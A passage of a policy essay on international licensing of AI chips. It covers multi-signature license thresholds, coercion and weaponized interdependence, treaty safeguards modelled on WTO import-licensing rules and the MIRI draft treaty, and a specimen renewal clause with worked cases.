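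If a treaty's binding criteria require its licensing body to refuse renewal because 600 chips are missing, the body is carrying out the treaty by refusing, and the host state agreed to this result in advance. People may call the refusal a sanction, particularly if the treaty prescribes it as a penalty, but it isn't unilateral. But if the operator meets every criterion and one member blocks renewal over a tariff dispute, "unilateral sanction" describes the politics accurately, even though the decision is formally collective. That refusal breaks the body's own rules and probably the blocking member's treaty obligations. To bring a claim against that member, the host state would have to find out which one it was.

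## Who can withhold a license, and what leverage that gives

Al Ramiah and colleagues would let "key stakeholders" approve or deny renewals, which could mean one ministry or fifteen governments. The number matters because engineers can build chips that need several signatures on each license, and requiring more signatures means fewer parties have to refuse to stop the chips.

### How many have to sign

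Under a k-of-n rule, n parties, called keyholders, each hold a signing key, and a license is valid once any k of them have signed it. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed this rule for flexHEG firmware so that no government could impose new restrictions on everyone's chips by itself. Petrie later suggested it for licenses to protect against key theft. If a license needs three signatures, a thief with one key can't license any chips.

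A license fails when fewer than k keyholders are willing to sign, so it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block one. With five keyholders and three signatures required, two refusals change nothing, because the other three can still sign. A third refusal blocks the license. (Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few.)

Suppose each of five keyholders withholds its signature from one renewal in ten, independently of the others. If all five must sign, the chance of renewal is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59.0%. If four signatures are enough, the cases where exactly one keyholder withholds also count. Those add 5 × 0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.1, or 32.8%, for a total of 91.9% after rounding. The last column assumes 6.8-day licenses, or about 54 renewals a year:

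| Signatures required | Refusals that block | Chance of renewal | Failed renewals a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 59.0% | 22 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 91.9% | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99.1% | One every two years |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Over 99.9% | Almost none |

A 91.9% chance means that the data center loses its licenses about four times a year, which is too often for a company to plan a training run of several months.

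The threshold also determines how much damage a lost or stolen key does. If the chips need all five signatures, a thief has to steal five keys, but losing one key would permanently disable every chip. If one signature is enough, the chips can keep running after four keys are lost, but a thief needs only one to license all of them. Security engineers therefore have reason to want a high threshold, and operators who fear being cut off a low one.

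### Keyholders who act together

It is fair to assume that keyholders fail to sign independently of one another if the cause is a backlog or a broken server, but governments that refuse for political reasons are more likely to refuse together.

Suppose a license needs signatures from three of five governments, and each refuses one renewal in ten. If they decide independently, the chance of renewal is 99.1%. If three of them are allies who always sign or refuse together, it falls to 90%. The data center then depends entirely on the allies, because the other two governments can neither issue a license nor block one.

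Two allied governments can neither issue nor block licenses under a three-signature rule. They could block licenses if the chips needed four signatures, and issue them if the chips needed only two. A threshold of three is therefore the best protection against pairs of allies and the worst against groups of three. Whoever chooses the threshold has to guess which governments will be allies for as long as the chips are in use.

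In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), one of the computer scientists behind the idea, proposes that a quorum of keyholders should be able to change the quorum. A scheme could then start with one government or a few and admit others later without requiring new chips. But a group with enough signatures to admit a keyholder might also have enough to expel one.

Average refusal rates also don't show when the refusals happen. An alliance that signs 49 renewals in a year and refuses five has a renewal rate of about 91%. If it chooses to make all five refusals during a trade dispute, the operator loses five consecutive weeks.

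### One signature or all of them

Aarne and Petrie suggest that a license could be valid with a signature from any one of a set of major states. A government that wanted to punish an operator by disabling its chips would then need every other state in the set to refuse to sign too. This protects operators from coercion about as well as any signature threshold can.

Because one signature is enough to renew a license, a single ally can protect a violator. Suppose four of five keyholders have good evidence that a country is training a prohibited model, and the fifth is that country's ally. The ally can sign the country's licenses every week, and the chips will keep running. A violator that holds a key itself doesn't need an ally. A one-signature license therefore works mainly against owners whom no major state will help, such as smugglers and terrorists.

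Raising the threshold for renewing a license makes it harder to protect a violator and easier to coerce an innocent state. If renewal requires k of n keyholders, a violator needs k of them on its side, and a coercer needs n − k + 1 to block renewal. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so no threshold makes both difficult. With five keyholders and a threshold of four, for example, the violator needs four keyholders and the coercer needs only two.

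Aarne and Petrie prefer to require unanimity among a small set of approvers for changes to the rules on flexHEG devices. They also consider majority or supermajority voting, but expect each major state to demand enough votes to block a change, since the others could otherwise write rules against it. The drawback of unanimity is that the approver least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers tends to make the rules looser and slower to change. Smaller states have little reason to join if they are left out, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that those states could share one approver's seat.

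If a majority of approvers can extend expiring firmware, no single approver can lock everyone's devices. With three approvers, however, any two can refuse the extension and make demands of the third as the deadline approaches. Their own devices would lock too, so the threat is credible only if they can cope with a shutdown better than the third, perhaps because they have more old chips that need no signature.

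Letting any single approver extend the firmware would end that kind of blackmail, but it would permit a quieter abuse. Suppose every approver signs a stricter version after new evidence of danger, and one of them secretly signs an extension of the old version for its own data centers. The devices there can't detect that a newer version exists. Aarne and Petrie discuss three remedies:

- Requiring more signatures for an extension would make secrecy harder, but it would also bring back the danger of blackmail.
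- Chips could prove which version they are running and be unable to return to an older one. But a government could claim that some chips were lost in transit and so can't be checked.
- Each approver's key could sit inside a flexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver can't sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

If a license needs only one signature, a keyholder could sign licenses for a secret data center without telling the others. A three-signature rule would require at least two other keyholders to take part.

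Aarne and Petrie also give a reason to accept the veto. Advanced AI could affect everyone, perhaps catastrophically, so it may be reasonable to require every major power's consent before its development continues. They think this would be most feasible if the veto covered only chips used for research and development. Chips running hospitals or other critical systems could fall back on a baseline allowance.

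Under one license-based proposal, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing. This power is not expected to be used regularly, but it would give states that are behind in AI some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share technology. That pressure is much like the throttling the proposal warns against when a group of states controls the rules. The difference may be whether the leading state accepted the veto in advance and knew what the others might use it for.

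### An issuer whose own chips keep running

Withholding a license is most useful as a threat when it does the issuer little harm. An issuer that refuses another country's licenses keeps its own data centers running, unlike an approver that lets shared firmware expire. The issuer may lose a fee and some future sales, but its companies may gain customers from the other country's data centers that stopped running.

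Political scientists call this kind of advantage weaponized interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can use its position in a network to "gain a bargaining advantage over others". The definition doesn't require the actor to cut anyone off. An issuer that has never refused a renewal may still get concessions from a government that fears it will.

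*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that global networks tend to develop hubs through which most of the traffic passes, and that a state with authority over a hub gains two kinds of power. The state can cut others off, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect, and it can collect information, which the paper calls the panopticon effect. A licensing agency might have both kinds of power, since every renewal request gives it information even if it never refuses one.

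To cut other states off from a network, a state needs domestic institutions that let it do so, as well as a hub on its territory. Farrell and Newman compare the network banks use to send payment instructions with the internet. In the payment network, the United States and its allies had the jurisdiction and domestic institutions to demand information and cut countries off, provided they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could demand information without its allies' consent, but had no domestic institutions that would let it cut other states off. A government whose chipmaker holds the signing key may likewise need a law that lets it order the company to refuse license renewals. If allied governments hold separate keys, the signature threshold determines how many of them have to agree.

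Farrell and Newman were arguing against political scientists who expect dependence to run in both directions. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, for example, thought that global networks would have several competing hubs and that one-sided advantages would shrink over time. Chip licensing partly supports their view, because China can respond to pressure over chips by delaying rare-earth licenses, and an issuer that needs rare-earth magnets will hesitate to apply that pressure. A country with neither chips nor rare earths cannot retaliate this way, so the leverage is greatest over states that are unlikely to lead in AI anyway.

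### When withholding makes cheating pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a state would break an AI agreement. Two rival blocs both comply at first, and each can choose to cheat in secret. When one detects the other's cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and they race. Neither gains by cheating first if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. The model measures it against the value of both sides complying, which it sets at 1.
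- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect, which here means to break the agreement.

Losing the race counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. The left side is therefore the expected value of defecting first.

As an example, Aarne and Petrie assume that U(W) is at most 1.5 and P(doom) is at least 0.1. They base the P(doom) figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They think the risk would be higher without international coordination. With U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as the first defector's chance of winning is below about 74%.

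The model doesn't include licenses, so applying it to withholding is only an illustration. Suppose the first state to defect would have a 60% chance of winning, because its rival would detect the cheating and start racing soon after. The expected value of defecting is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, so complying is better. Now suppose the defector also issues the rival's licenses and stops renewing them on the day the rival finds out. The rival's chips are idle when it most needs them, and the defector's chance of winning rises to, say, 80%. The expected value of defecting is then 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, so defecting is better.

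The rival's expected value falls from 0.54 to 0.27. If the rival held the key to the defector's chips instead, cutting off those chips would reduce the defector's chance of winning and make cheating less attractive. This supports Aarne and Petrie's mutual veto, at least until one side learns to run its chips without a license.

Smaller acts of coercion could also undermine an agreement. If an issuer keeps using renewals to extract concessions, staying in the agreement might be worth only 0.8 to the other state. That state would then gain by defecting, even though the race had not changed and defecting was still worth the original 0.81.

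The inequality also implies that, if a race is dangerous enough, no state would start one even if it were certain to win. Aarne and Petrie print this cutoff as P(doom) > 1/U(W), but setting P(W|D) to 1 in their condition gives P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). When winning is worth 1.5, the correct cutoff is 33% and the printed one is 67%. The error matters more when winning is worth 3, where the correct cutoff is 67% and the printed one is 33%. Under the printed cutoff, a 40% risk would deter every state, but a state certain of winning would get 3 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 by defecting, more than the 1 it would get by cooperating.

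These results depend heavily on how much a state values winning. If U(W) is 2 instead of 1.5, a state does better by defecting even at the original 60%, since 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 is also 1.08. The model also treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic and that correcting it could make defection more tempting. The basic model covers only the collapse of an agreement, so it can't show how much pressure a state will tolerate before it leaves.

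### How buyers respond

Buyers have already reacted to the possibility of remote shutdown. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Tang (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* that the Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to China to resume about two weeks earlier. According to Xinhua (2025), the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

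Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely, and the regulator's statement gave no technical evidence of one. The suspicion had some basis, because an American lawmaker had proposed combining location checks with restrictions on starting the chips up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that within two weeks of the summons, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The warnings may also have been meant to help Chinese chipmakers.

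Nvidia rejects a remote off switch in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calling it a single point of failure and comparing it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access undermined users' trust.

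Some of these objections concern secret controls, which a licensing regime could avoid. Dalrymple wants owners to be able to trust that flexHEG hardware will restrict their computing only under published policies. Requiring several signatures would also make the system less dependent on a single key. But neither published policies nor multiple signatures would resolve the parking brake objection, because a buyer who knows exactly how the license works, and which five governments sign it, still has a machine that others can stop.

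Publishing the design may not reassure a buyer either. Aarne and Petrie consider letting rival blocs build protective parts for each other's chips, but advise against it for the processor that enforces the rules. A bloc could deliberately put flaws in its licensing mechanism and later use them to restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. A formal right to sign licenses would not help a buyer whose supplier could stop the chips another way.

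Buyers also have to consider that a supplier's government may change its mind. In March 2026, three months after the United States agreed to H200 sales to China, two senators responded to revelations about smuggling by asking the Commerce Department to consider suspending all active export licenses for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and for intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore (Tom's Hardware, *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*). The suspension would have affected customers who had smuggled nothing, but not the chips they already had. If those chips had carried expiring licenses, the senators could also have asked for renewals to be withheld.

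A country that can make its own AI chips can escape this leverage. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state with an independent chip industry could gradually leave a flexHEG agreement by producing ordinary chips again, which would give the others time to react. They add that no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and that states could keep production divided among themselves to prevent any one of them from leaving alone.

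The United States is trying to slow China's progress towards a chip industry of its own. The Match Act, which Congress may pass with this year's defense bill, would press American allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment for China. Its supporters argue that this could make it harder for China to develop advanced AI chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A buyer might conclude that it should build its own industry while it still can. If so, an issuer that uses its leverage often will have less of it later, at least over countries large enough to replace its chips.

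The leverage would also take time to develop. Petrie expects new chips to take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the older ones. Until then, a country that loses its licenses could move its most important work to chips that don't require a license.

### Verification without an off switch

Aarne and Petrie think states would probably do better with an agreement based on verification alone, in which flexHEGs provide evidence but can't stop the chips. An operator would know what it was being asked to prove and could refuse. If it did, its chips would keep running while other governments decided how to respond.

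Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks on Nvidia's H100. It is much harder to prove what a chip has computed without revealing the owner's secrets.

Even with verification, governments could impose an undeclared sanction on a state by delaying its purchases of new chips and claiming that the delay was administrative. But the state would keep the chips it already had, as the memory chip factories in China kept their machines.

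In Aarne and Petrie's model, verification keeps the first defector's chance of winning close to 50%, because its rival can respond as soon as it detects the cheating. With their other figures, defecting is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, well below the value of complying. They see one important exception, though they don't currently find it plausible. If a few hours of prohibited computing could give a state a decisive advantage, its rival might have no time to respond.

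Verification also does little about an owner who doesn't mind being caught. A criminal group with stolen chips can refuse verification, and so can a government with "missing" chips in a secret data center. Other states can stop selling to that country, but they can't disable the chips it already has.

The main weakness is that if the agreement collapses, every party would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, which Aarne and Petrie call a "compute overhang", and could immediately use them for the training it had promised to avoid. They point out that a more dangerous race might make states less willing to start one. In the model, raising P(doom) from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the value of defecting from 0.68 to 0.53. But if a government defects anyway, its rivals can't stop its chips and will have a strong incentive to start prohibited training of their own.

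## Treaty terms that could limit the issuer's discretion

A treaty could remove the issuer's discretion by requiring it to renew every license unless the chips had exceeded a numerical limit. States worried about undeclared sanctions might like that, but it would sometimes force the issuer to license chips it had good reason to stop.

Drafters usually propose to limit the computation used in a training run, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Such a limit would go out of date, because developers need less and less computation for the same result. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations will achieve in two years what takes 9 ×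 10<sup>24</sup> today. Progress can also come suddenly. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

Companies can also exploit a fixed rule. A paper by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) contains a full draft treaty that requires monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025. A company could avoid monitoring by keeping its chips in separate groups of 15. The draft forbids splitting up clusters "to evade this requirement", so somebody has to judge why a company arranged its chips that way.

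If an inspector can't find 600 chips, the operator may have lost them, sold them or miscounted. An issuer that had to keep licensing the chips until someone proved diversion would give the operator a reason to search slowly. Some evidence will also come from intelligence agencies that won't let anyone publish it. Article X of the MIRI draft calls the parties' own information gathering "a key source of information", so an issuer that could act only on public evidence would have to disregard much of what it knew.

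Someone therefore has to exercise judgment, but that doesn't have to be the issuer, and the treaty can allow more judgment in some decisions than in others.

### Pausing everyone and refusing one country

Most unforeseen dangers affect everyone, so an issuer can respond to them without singling anyone out. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise the computation limit regularly. The panel could lower the limit whenever a model matched the previous best performance with less computation, and would leave a wide safety margin because AI model tests are imprecise. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its thresholds without a full parliamentary vote. The panel would have a good deal of discretion, but each new limit would apply to every country.

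The grounds for refusing to renew one country's licenses need much tighter limits than the grounds for a pause that also covers the issuer's own data centers. Refusing one country does the issuer little harm, whereas a pause that also restricts the issuer is a poor way to apply pressure in an unrelated dispute. The evidence for a pause also tends to concern a training method rather than anyone's conduct, so there may be no accused party to give a hearing.

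One objection to a general pause is that, if mistaken, it does far more total damage than a mistaken pause on one country. Another is that it can still hurt one country most, for example by interrupting a large training run there. A general pause therefore needs a strict time limit, even if its grounds are broad.

Article III of the MIRI draft sensibly puts a time limit on emergency changes. It creates a technical body whose head can change the computation limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, approves it. This lets an official act on the day of a discovery, but restores the old limits if the two governments can't agree.

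Article IV gives the technical body too much discretion over individual training runs. If monitoring shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the body can pause a run until it considers the run safe, with no time limit. One argument for this is that the evidence concerns that particular run, but it means an order against one company can last longer than an emergency rule for the whole world.

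### Limits on the grounds

A treaty can list the only grounds on which the issuer may refuse to renew a license, which stops the issuer from inventing new conditions at renewal. The issuer can still read a listed ground broadly. If the list includes "failure to cooperate with inspectors", the issuer can request an inspection on a date when the operator can't receive one, then treat the operator's refusal as a failure to cooperate. Each ground should therefore describe something an outsider could check, and changing the list should require a treaty amendment.

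The treaty could go further and require renewal unless there is a compliance finding against the operator. The issuer could not then refuse on suspicion, or leave an investigation open for a year while the chips stand idle. The drawback is that an operator that is cheating keeps using its chips until somebody establishes the breach.

How much a delay in reaching a finding matters depends on how many chips the violator has. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most their draft allows in one training run. At the same speed per chip, 20,000 H100s would need about 14 hours, too little time for a finding or the expiry of a one-week license to stop the run. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take those 20,000 chips about 58 days, so a quick finding could still interrupt it.

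A treaty could ban the issuer from tying license renewal to unrelated demands, such as a cut in car tariffs. Aarne and Petrie propose that states commit to using a flexHEG agreement only against genuine threats to international security, and suggest putting protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions. A national law might let an official or a chipmaker challenge an improper order in the issuing state's own courts. But a government can call almost any industry a security matter, and it can slow a rival down by withholding renewals without making any demand.

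An equal-treatment clause addresses selective refusals and delays. The usual way around such a clause is a rule that names no country but affects only one. Aarne and Petrie consider programming chips to reject future rules that favor or harm particular states, but find it hard to define such rules precisely enough for a machine. A tribunal could apply a vaguer standard, as courts do in discrimination cases, but would take longer to decide.

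A requirement that reductions be proportionate would limit how many chips the issuer can stop. Since each license covers one chip, an issuer with doubts about 600 chips can refuse to renew only those 600 licenses. If the treaty allows the issuer to stop additional chips as a penalty, the operator should choose which ones. Otherwise the issuer could pick chips whose loss would halt a training run across the whole data center.

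### Limits on the procedure

In the Mexican landfill case, one agency refused to renew the permit even though the environmental prosecutor had imposed only fines. Having two agencies helped the company win compensation later, but it didn't keep the landfill open. Separating the body that finds the facts from the one that issues licenses protects an operator only if the findings bind the issuer. Even then, the issuer may try to influence the fact-finding body through its budget or appointments, or by withholding evidence.

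The treaty should address silence and delay with deemed approval, under which an application counts as approved if the issuer hasn't answered by a deadline. An issuer can get around the deadline by asking for another document on the last day and restarting the clock. To prevent this, the treaty could allow only one request for further information per application, early in the period.

A treaty requirement to give written reasons would make an unexplained refusal a breach in itself. A lazy or dishonest issuer will write "security concerns" every time, so the treaty should require it to name the ground, the chips and the finding it relies on. The treaty should also prevent the issuer from relying on different reasons later, so that the operator has a fixed case to answer. Venezuela's government relied on different reasons at the RCTV hearing, seven years after the minister's letter.

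### The WTO's import licensing rules

Many of these terms already exist in the WTO's *Agreement on Import Licensing Procedures*, which applies when a government makes importers apply for permission before bringing in goods. The agreement divides licensing into automatic and non-automatic.

Licensing is automatic if the government approves the application "in all cases". According to USTR's *Import Licensing*, a guide from the United States Trade Representative, such systems are meant only to monitor imports. A government might use one to count how much steel is coming in, for example. Under Article 2 of the agreement, automatic licensing counts as a trade restriction unless it meets several conditions:

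- Everyone who meets the legal requirements for importing the goods is equally eligible for a license.
- Importers can apply on any working day before the goods clear customs.
- The government approves complete applications immediately if it can, and within 10 working days at most.

In trade law, then, "automatic" describes the approval and not, as with chips, the halt.

All other import licensing is non-automatic, meaning the government sets conditions or limits quantities. Under Article 3, the government has 30 days to process an application if it handles applications as they arrive, and 60 days if it considers them all together. It must publish enough information for traders to know the basis on which it grants licenses. An applicant who is refused a license can ask why and has a right of appeal or review under national law.

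Some less prominent provisions would help against subtler forms of nonrenewal. A license's term must not be so short that it prevents imports. Governments may not refuse an application over minor paperwork errors, or make an applicant deal with more than three agencies. They must also tell any member with an interest in the trade how many licenses they have recently granted and how they distributed them among supplying countries. With that information, a state could check whether its companies were waiting longer or receiving less than others.

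The agreement would still be a weak model if states copied it unchanged. The 30-day and 60-day limits don't apply when the delay is outside the government's control, and an application isn't deemed approved if the government misses them. An exporter must rely on its government to bring a WTO complaint, which can take years. Members keep the GATT's security exception and need not disclose confidential information if doing so would harm the public interest. USTR notes that the agreement covers licensing procedures and does not directly address whether the underlying restriction is lawful.

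The time limits are also too long for weekly licenses, because ten working days is two weeks and the licenses in the earlier example last 7.7 days. Chip licenses could last 30 days, which would require an allowance of about 3.9 × 10<sup>15</sup> cycles at the assumed speed. Operators could then apply well before the current license expired.

A chip treaty could combine automatic and conditional licensing. The issuer would automatically approve applications from every registered operator, using them only to keep track of the chips. It would move an operator to conditional licensing only after a finding of noncompliance, and only until the operator had corrected the problem.

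### Reversing the vote on renewal

Under the old GATT system, a panel's ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, so the losing country could block it. Since 1995, under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, members adopt a panel's ruling unless they all agree to reject it or one side appeals. Diplomats call this reverse consensus. Rejecting a ruling would require the winning country's agreement, so adoption is practically certain unless there is an appeal.

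A treaty body could vote on licenses in the same way. The table shows what happens to a data center's chips under four rules, assuming the body has five members and they all vote.

| Rule | One member wants to refuse | Three want to refuse | Four want to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must approve | Chips stop | Chips stop | Chips stop |
| Three must approve | Chips run | Chips stop | Chips stop |
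| Renewal unless four refuse | Chips run | Chips run | Chips stop |
| Renewal unless all five refuse | Chips run | Chips run | Chips run |

Disagreement hurts the operator when all five must approve a renewal, but under full reverse consensus it hurts the states that suspect cheating. Those states could never stop chips in a member country, because that country would vote for its own renewal. Reverse consensus suits the WTO because its members vote on a ruling that independent panelists have already made. In a treaty body that had to judge the evidence itself, one ally's vote would be enough to protect any violator.

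Renewing a license unless four of the five members refuse is a reasonable compromise. Requiring two signatures would also let four members block renewal, but under that rule, members who were absent or abstained would count toward the four.

The WTO's experience also shows that a government can shift its obstruction to a different vote. Members still appoint appeal judges by ordinary consensus, so the United States was able to block new appointments until, in December 2019, the Appellate Body had too few judges to hear appeals. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. If a licensing body reversed the consensus rule only for renewals, a member could instead refuse to appoint the people who establish the facts, much as Russia and China rejected candidates for the Iran panel.

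### What the draft agreements provide

Few people have written out an AI treaty in full. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 2025 MIRI draft has fifteen articles with commentary. None of the articles deals with renewing chip licenses, but several permit stopping or restricting computing.

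| Decision | Who makes it | Required finding | If the US and China disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a training run of 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations (Article IV) | One American and one Chinese inspector | That the code uses only approved techniques; other grounds for refusal left open | The run can't start |
| Pause a run (Article IV) | Technical body | Worrying capabilities or behavior | Either can veto the pause |
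| Power chips down (Article VII) | Technical body | That verification gives too little assurance | Either can veto the order |
| Disable chips remotely, if they have that feature (Article VII) | Executive Council | That nobody can verify compliance | The chips keep running |
| Make a state give up AI hardware (Article XI) | Executive Council | A violation | The state probably keeps it |

Only taking hardware away requires a finding that someone broke the agreement. Under Article VII, a state can lose the use of its chips because the available methods can't prove that it is complying, even if it is. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they believe one undetected project could lead to human extinction. But states don't share the risk equally, because the United States and China can each veto an order to power down their own chips, while a data center in India would depend on one of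 them to object.

Training approvals are the closest thing in the draft to license renewals. Each inspector may "withhold approval or require modifications". Article IV requires approvals, but not refusals, to be in writing. It sets no deadline for the inspectors and doesn't require them to treat similar applicants alike. An inspector could delay a company's training run for a month over a trade dispute without clearly breaking any of the article's terms.

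The company's government could complain under Article XI. The other state would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that didn't settle the matter, the complaint would go to the Executive Council, which has no deadline. The Council's two founding members are the states that supply the inspectors.

The draft sets much stricter terms for Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes on data centers. Under Article XII, a state needs credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. It must publish a statement that identifies its target and the conditions for stopping. It may not use the action as a pretext for regime change or other broader aims, and the Council reviews the action for compliance. An attack is graver than a withheld license, but drafters could apply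 most of these terms to license refusals with little change.

The draft favors approval in one place, Article VI, which gives sales of AI chips between parties a "presumption of approval". Sales of chipmaking equipment get no such presumption, because a country could use the equipment to build its own chip industry and then leave the agreement. A presumption is weaker than a duty to approve, but it puts the burden of explanation on whoever wants to refuse.

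In the commentary on Article XV, which concerns withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention hardware locks that would make chip licenses depend on continuing approval from several countries. If one country left the agreement, the others could stop approving its licenses. Scher and colleagues don't include this in the draft, and they don't discuss how to prevent countries from withholding approval for a member that stays.

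### A specimen clause and three cases

The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any published draft. It assumes that five parties each hold a signing key and that operators can load 30-day licenses in advance.

1. The issuer shall renew every license in full unless an independent panel finds that the operator (a) moved chips from their registered site without notice, (b) exceeded the training limit, or (c) refused an inspection that the treaty allows.
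2. No official of a party may sit on the panel. The panel shall decide within 20 days of an allegation. Meanwhile it may delay renewal for the chips in question by up to 14 days, but for no more than a tenth of the operator's chips.
3. A refusal shall cover only the chips that the finding concerns. If the operator acted knowingly, the panel may add up to the same number of its other chips, which the operator shall choose.
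4. The issuer shall give written reasons for any refusal or delay at least ten days before a license expires. Otherwise the renewal counts as approved, and the keyholders shall sign it.
5. No party shall make renewal depend on anything outside paragraph 1, or treat operators in similar positions differently.
6. The issuer may stop renewals for all operators, including those in every keyholder's territory, for up to 30 days. Renewals shall then resume unless four of the five parties vote to extend the pause.

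Suppose inspectors find that 600 of a company's 20,000 chips are missing. Shipping records show that the company sent them abroad, and the panel finds that it did so knowingly. The issuer can then refuse licenses for those 600 chips and up to 600 others, for a maximum of 6% of the company's chips. Some governments will consider that too mild for deliberate smuggling and will want fines as well.

The clause also delays enforcement. If the evidence arrives nine days before the licenses expire, it is too late to refuse the next ones, and the smuggled chips can run for another 39 days. In that time, 600 H100s could complete two training runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, since each would take about 19 days. With weekly licenses and no waiting period, they might not finish one.

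Suppose an informant tells a foreign intelligence service that 2,000 of the company's chips are running a prohibited project. The service shows the panel its evidence in private, early enough to affect the next renewal. The panel delays renewal for those chips and sends inspectors. A two-week delay should be long enough, since the MIRI draft would require access within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. If the inspectors find the project, the panel can rely on what they saw. If the company turns them away, that refusal is itself a ground for withholding renewal. Nobody has to identify the informant in either case.

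If the informant was wrong, the company loses up to two weeks of work on a tenth of its chips. The clause is less useful if the company can hide the project before the inspectors arrive, or if the intelligence service doesn't trust the panel with its evidence. In either case, the issuer would have to renew the licenses even if the suspicion was correct.

In the last case, two countries expel each other's diplomats after a spying scandal, and one wants to withhold the other's licenses. The dispute is not a ground for withholding them under paragraph 1, and if the issuer doesn't respond, the renewal counts as approved. A general pause would also stop the issuing government's own data centers. That government could make a false allegation of smuggling, but the panel would ask for evidence and could delay renewal for only a tenth of the chips. It would have been better off negotiating a security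 exception that each state interprets for itself, and some governments may refuse to sign the treaty without one.

A keyholder that wants to block renewal would have to break the treaty openly by refusing to sign the approved licenses, and persuade enough other keyholders to do the same. The country without licenses would have a strong legal claim because it wouldn't have to prove a motive, but its chips would still stop without the signatures.

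## Keeping chips running when an issuer refuses to sign

A treaty can oblige an issuer to renew a license, and a tribunal can rule that a refusal broke the treaty, but a stopped chip will restart only if someone with a working key signs a new license or has signed one beforehand.

The ruling may also come too late. Suppose an operator has 30 days left on its licenses when the issuer refuses to renew them, and a review of the refusal takes 60 days. The chips sit idle for the second half of the review, even if the operator wins. To avoid that, the operator needs a provisional extension, a temporary license that keeps the chips running until the reviewers decide.

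Longer licenses would also help, because an operator with 90 days left could wait for the ruling without losing any computing. But an operator that had broken the rules could keep running its chips too. Petrie's designs include no way to cancel a license that a chip has already loaded, so the issuer has to let it run out. If inspectors establish a breach at a random point in a 90-day license, the chips can run for another 45 days on average.

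The table shows both effects for a data center with 20,000 Nvidia H100s, at the speed Scher and colleagues assumed. The idle time is for an operator with a whole license left when the review begins.

| License length | Idle time in a 60-day review | Average wait before a violator's chips stop | Operations in that wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 days | 52 days | 4 days | 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
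| 90 days | None | 45 days | 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

An issuer that wants to do damage will refuse on the last day, and the operator then loses the full 60 days, however long its licenses are. A long license therefore protects the operator only if the issuer has to sign the next one early. If the issuer had to sign each 90-day license 60 days before the old one ran out, the operator would always have at least 60 days of licensed operation left. A violator would have between 60 and 150 days left, or 105 on average. Even 60 days is enough for 20,000 H100s to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

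The hardware may be another reason to use longer licenses. In the 2024 design, each chip has to record the licenses it has used in memory that the owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests spare eFuses, tiny connections that a chip can burn out once, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them free. If each license used up one, 100 eFuses would last about two years with weekly licenses and eight years with 30-day licenses.

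### The American rule on late decisions

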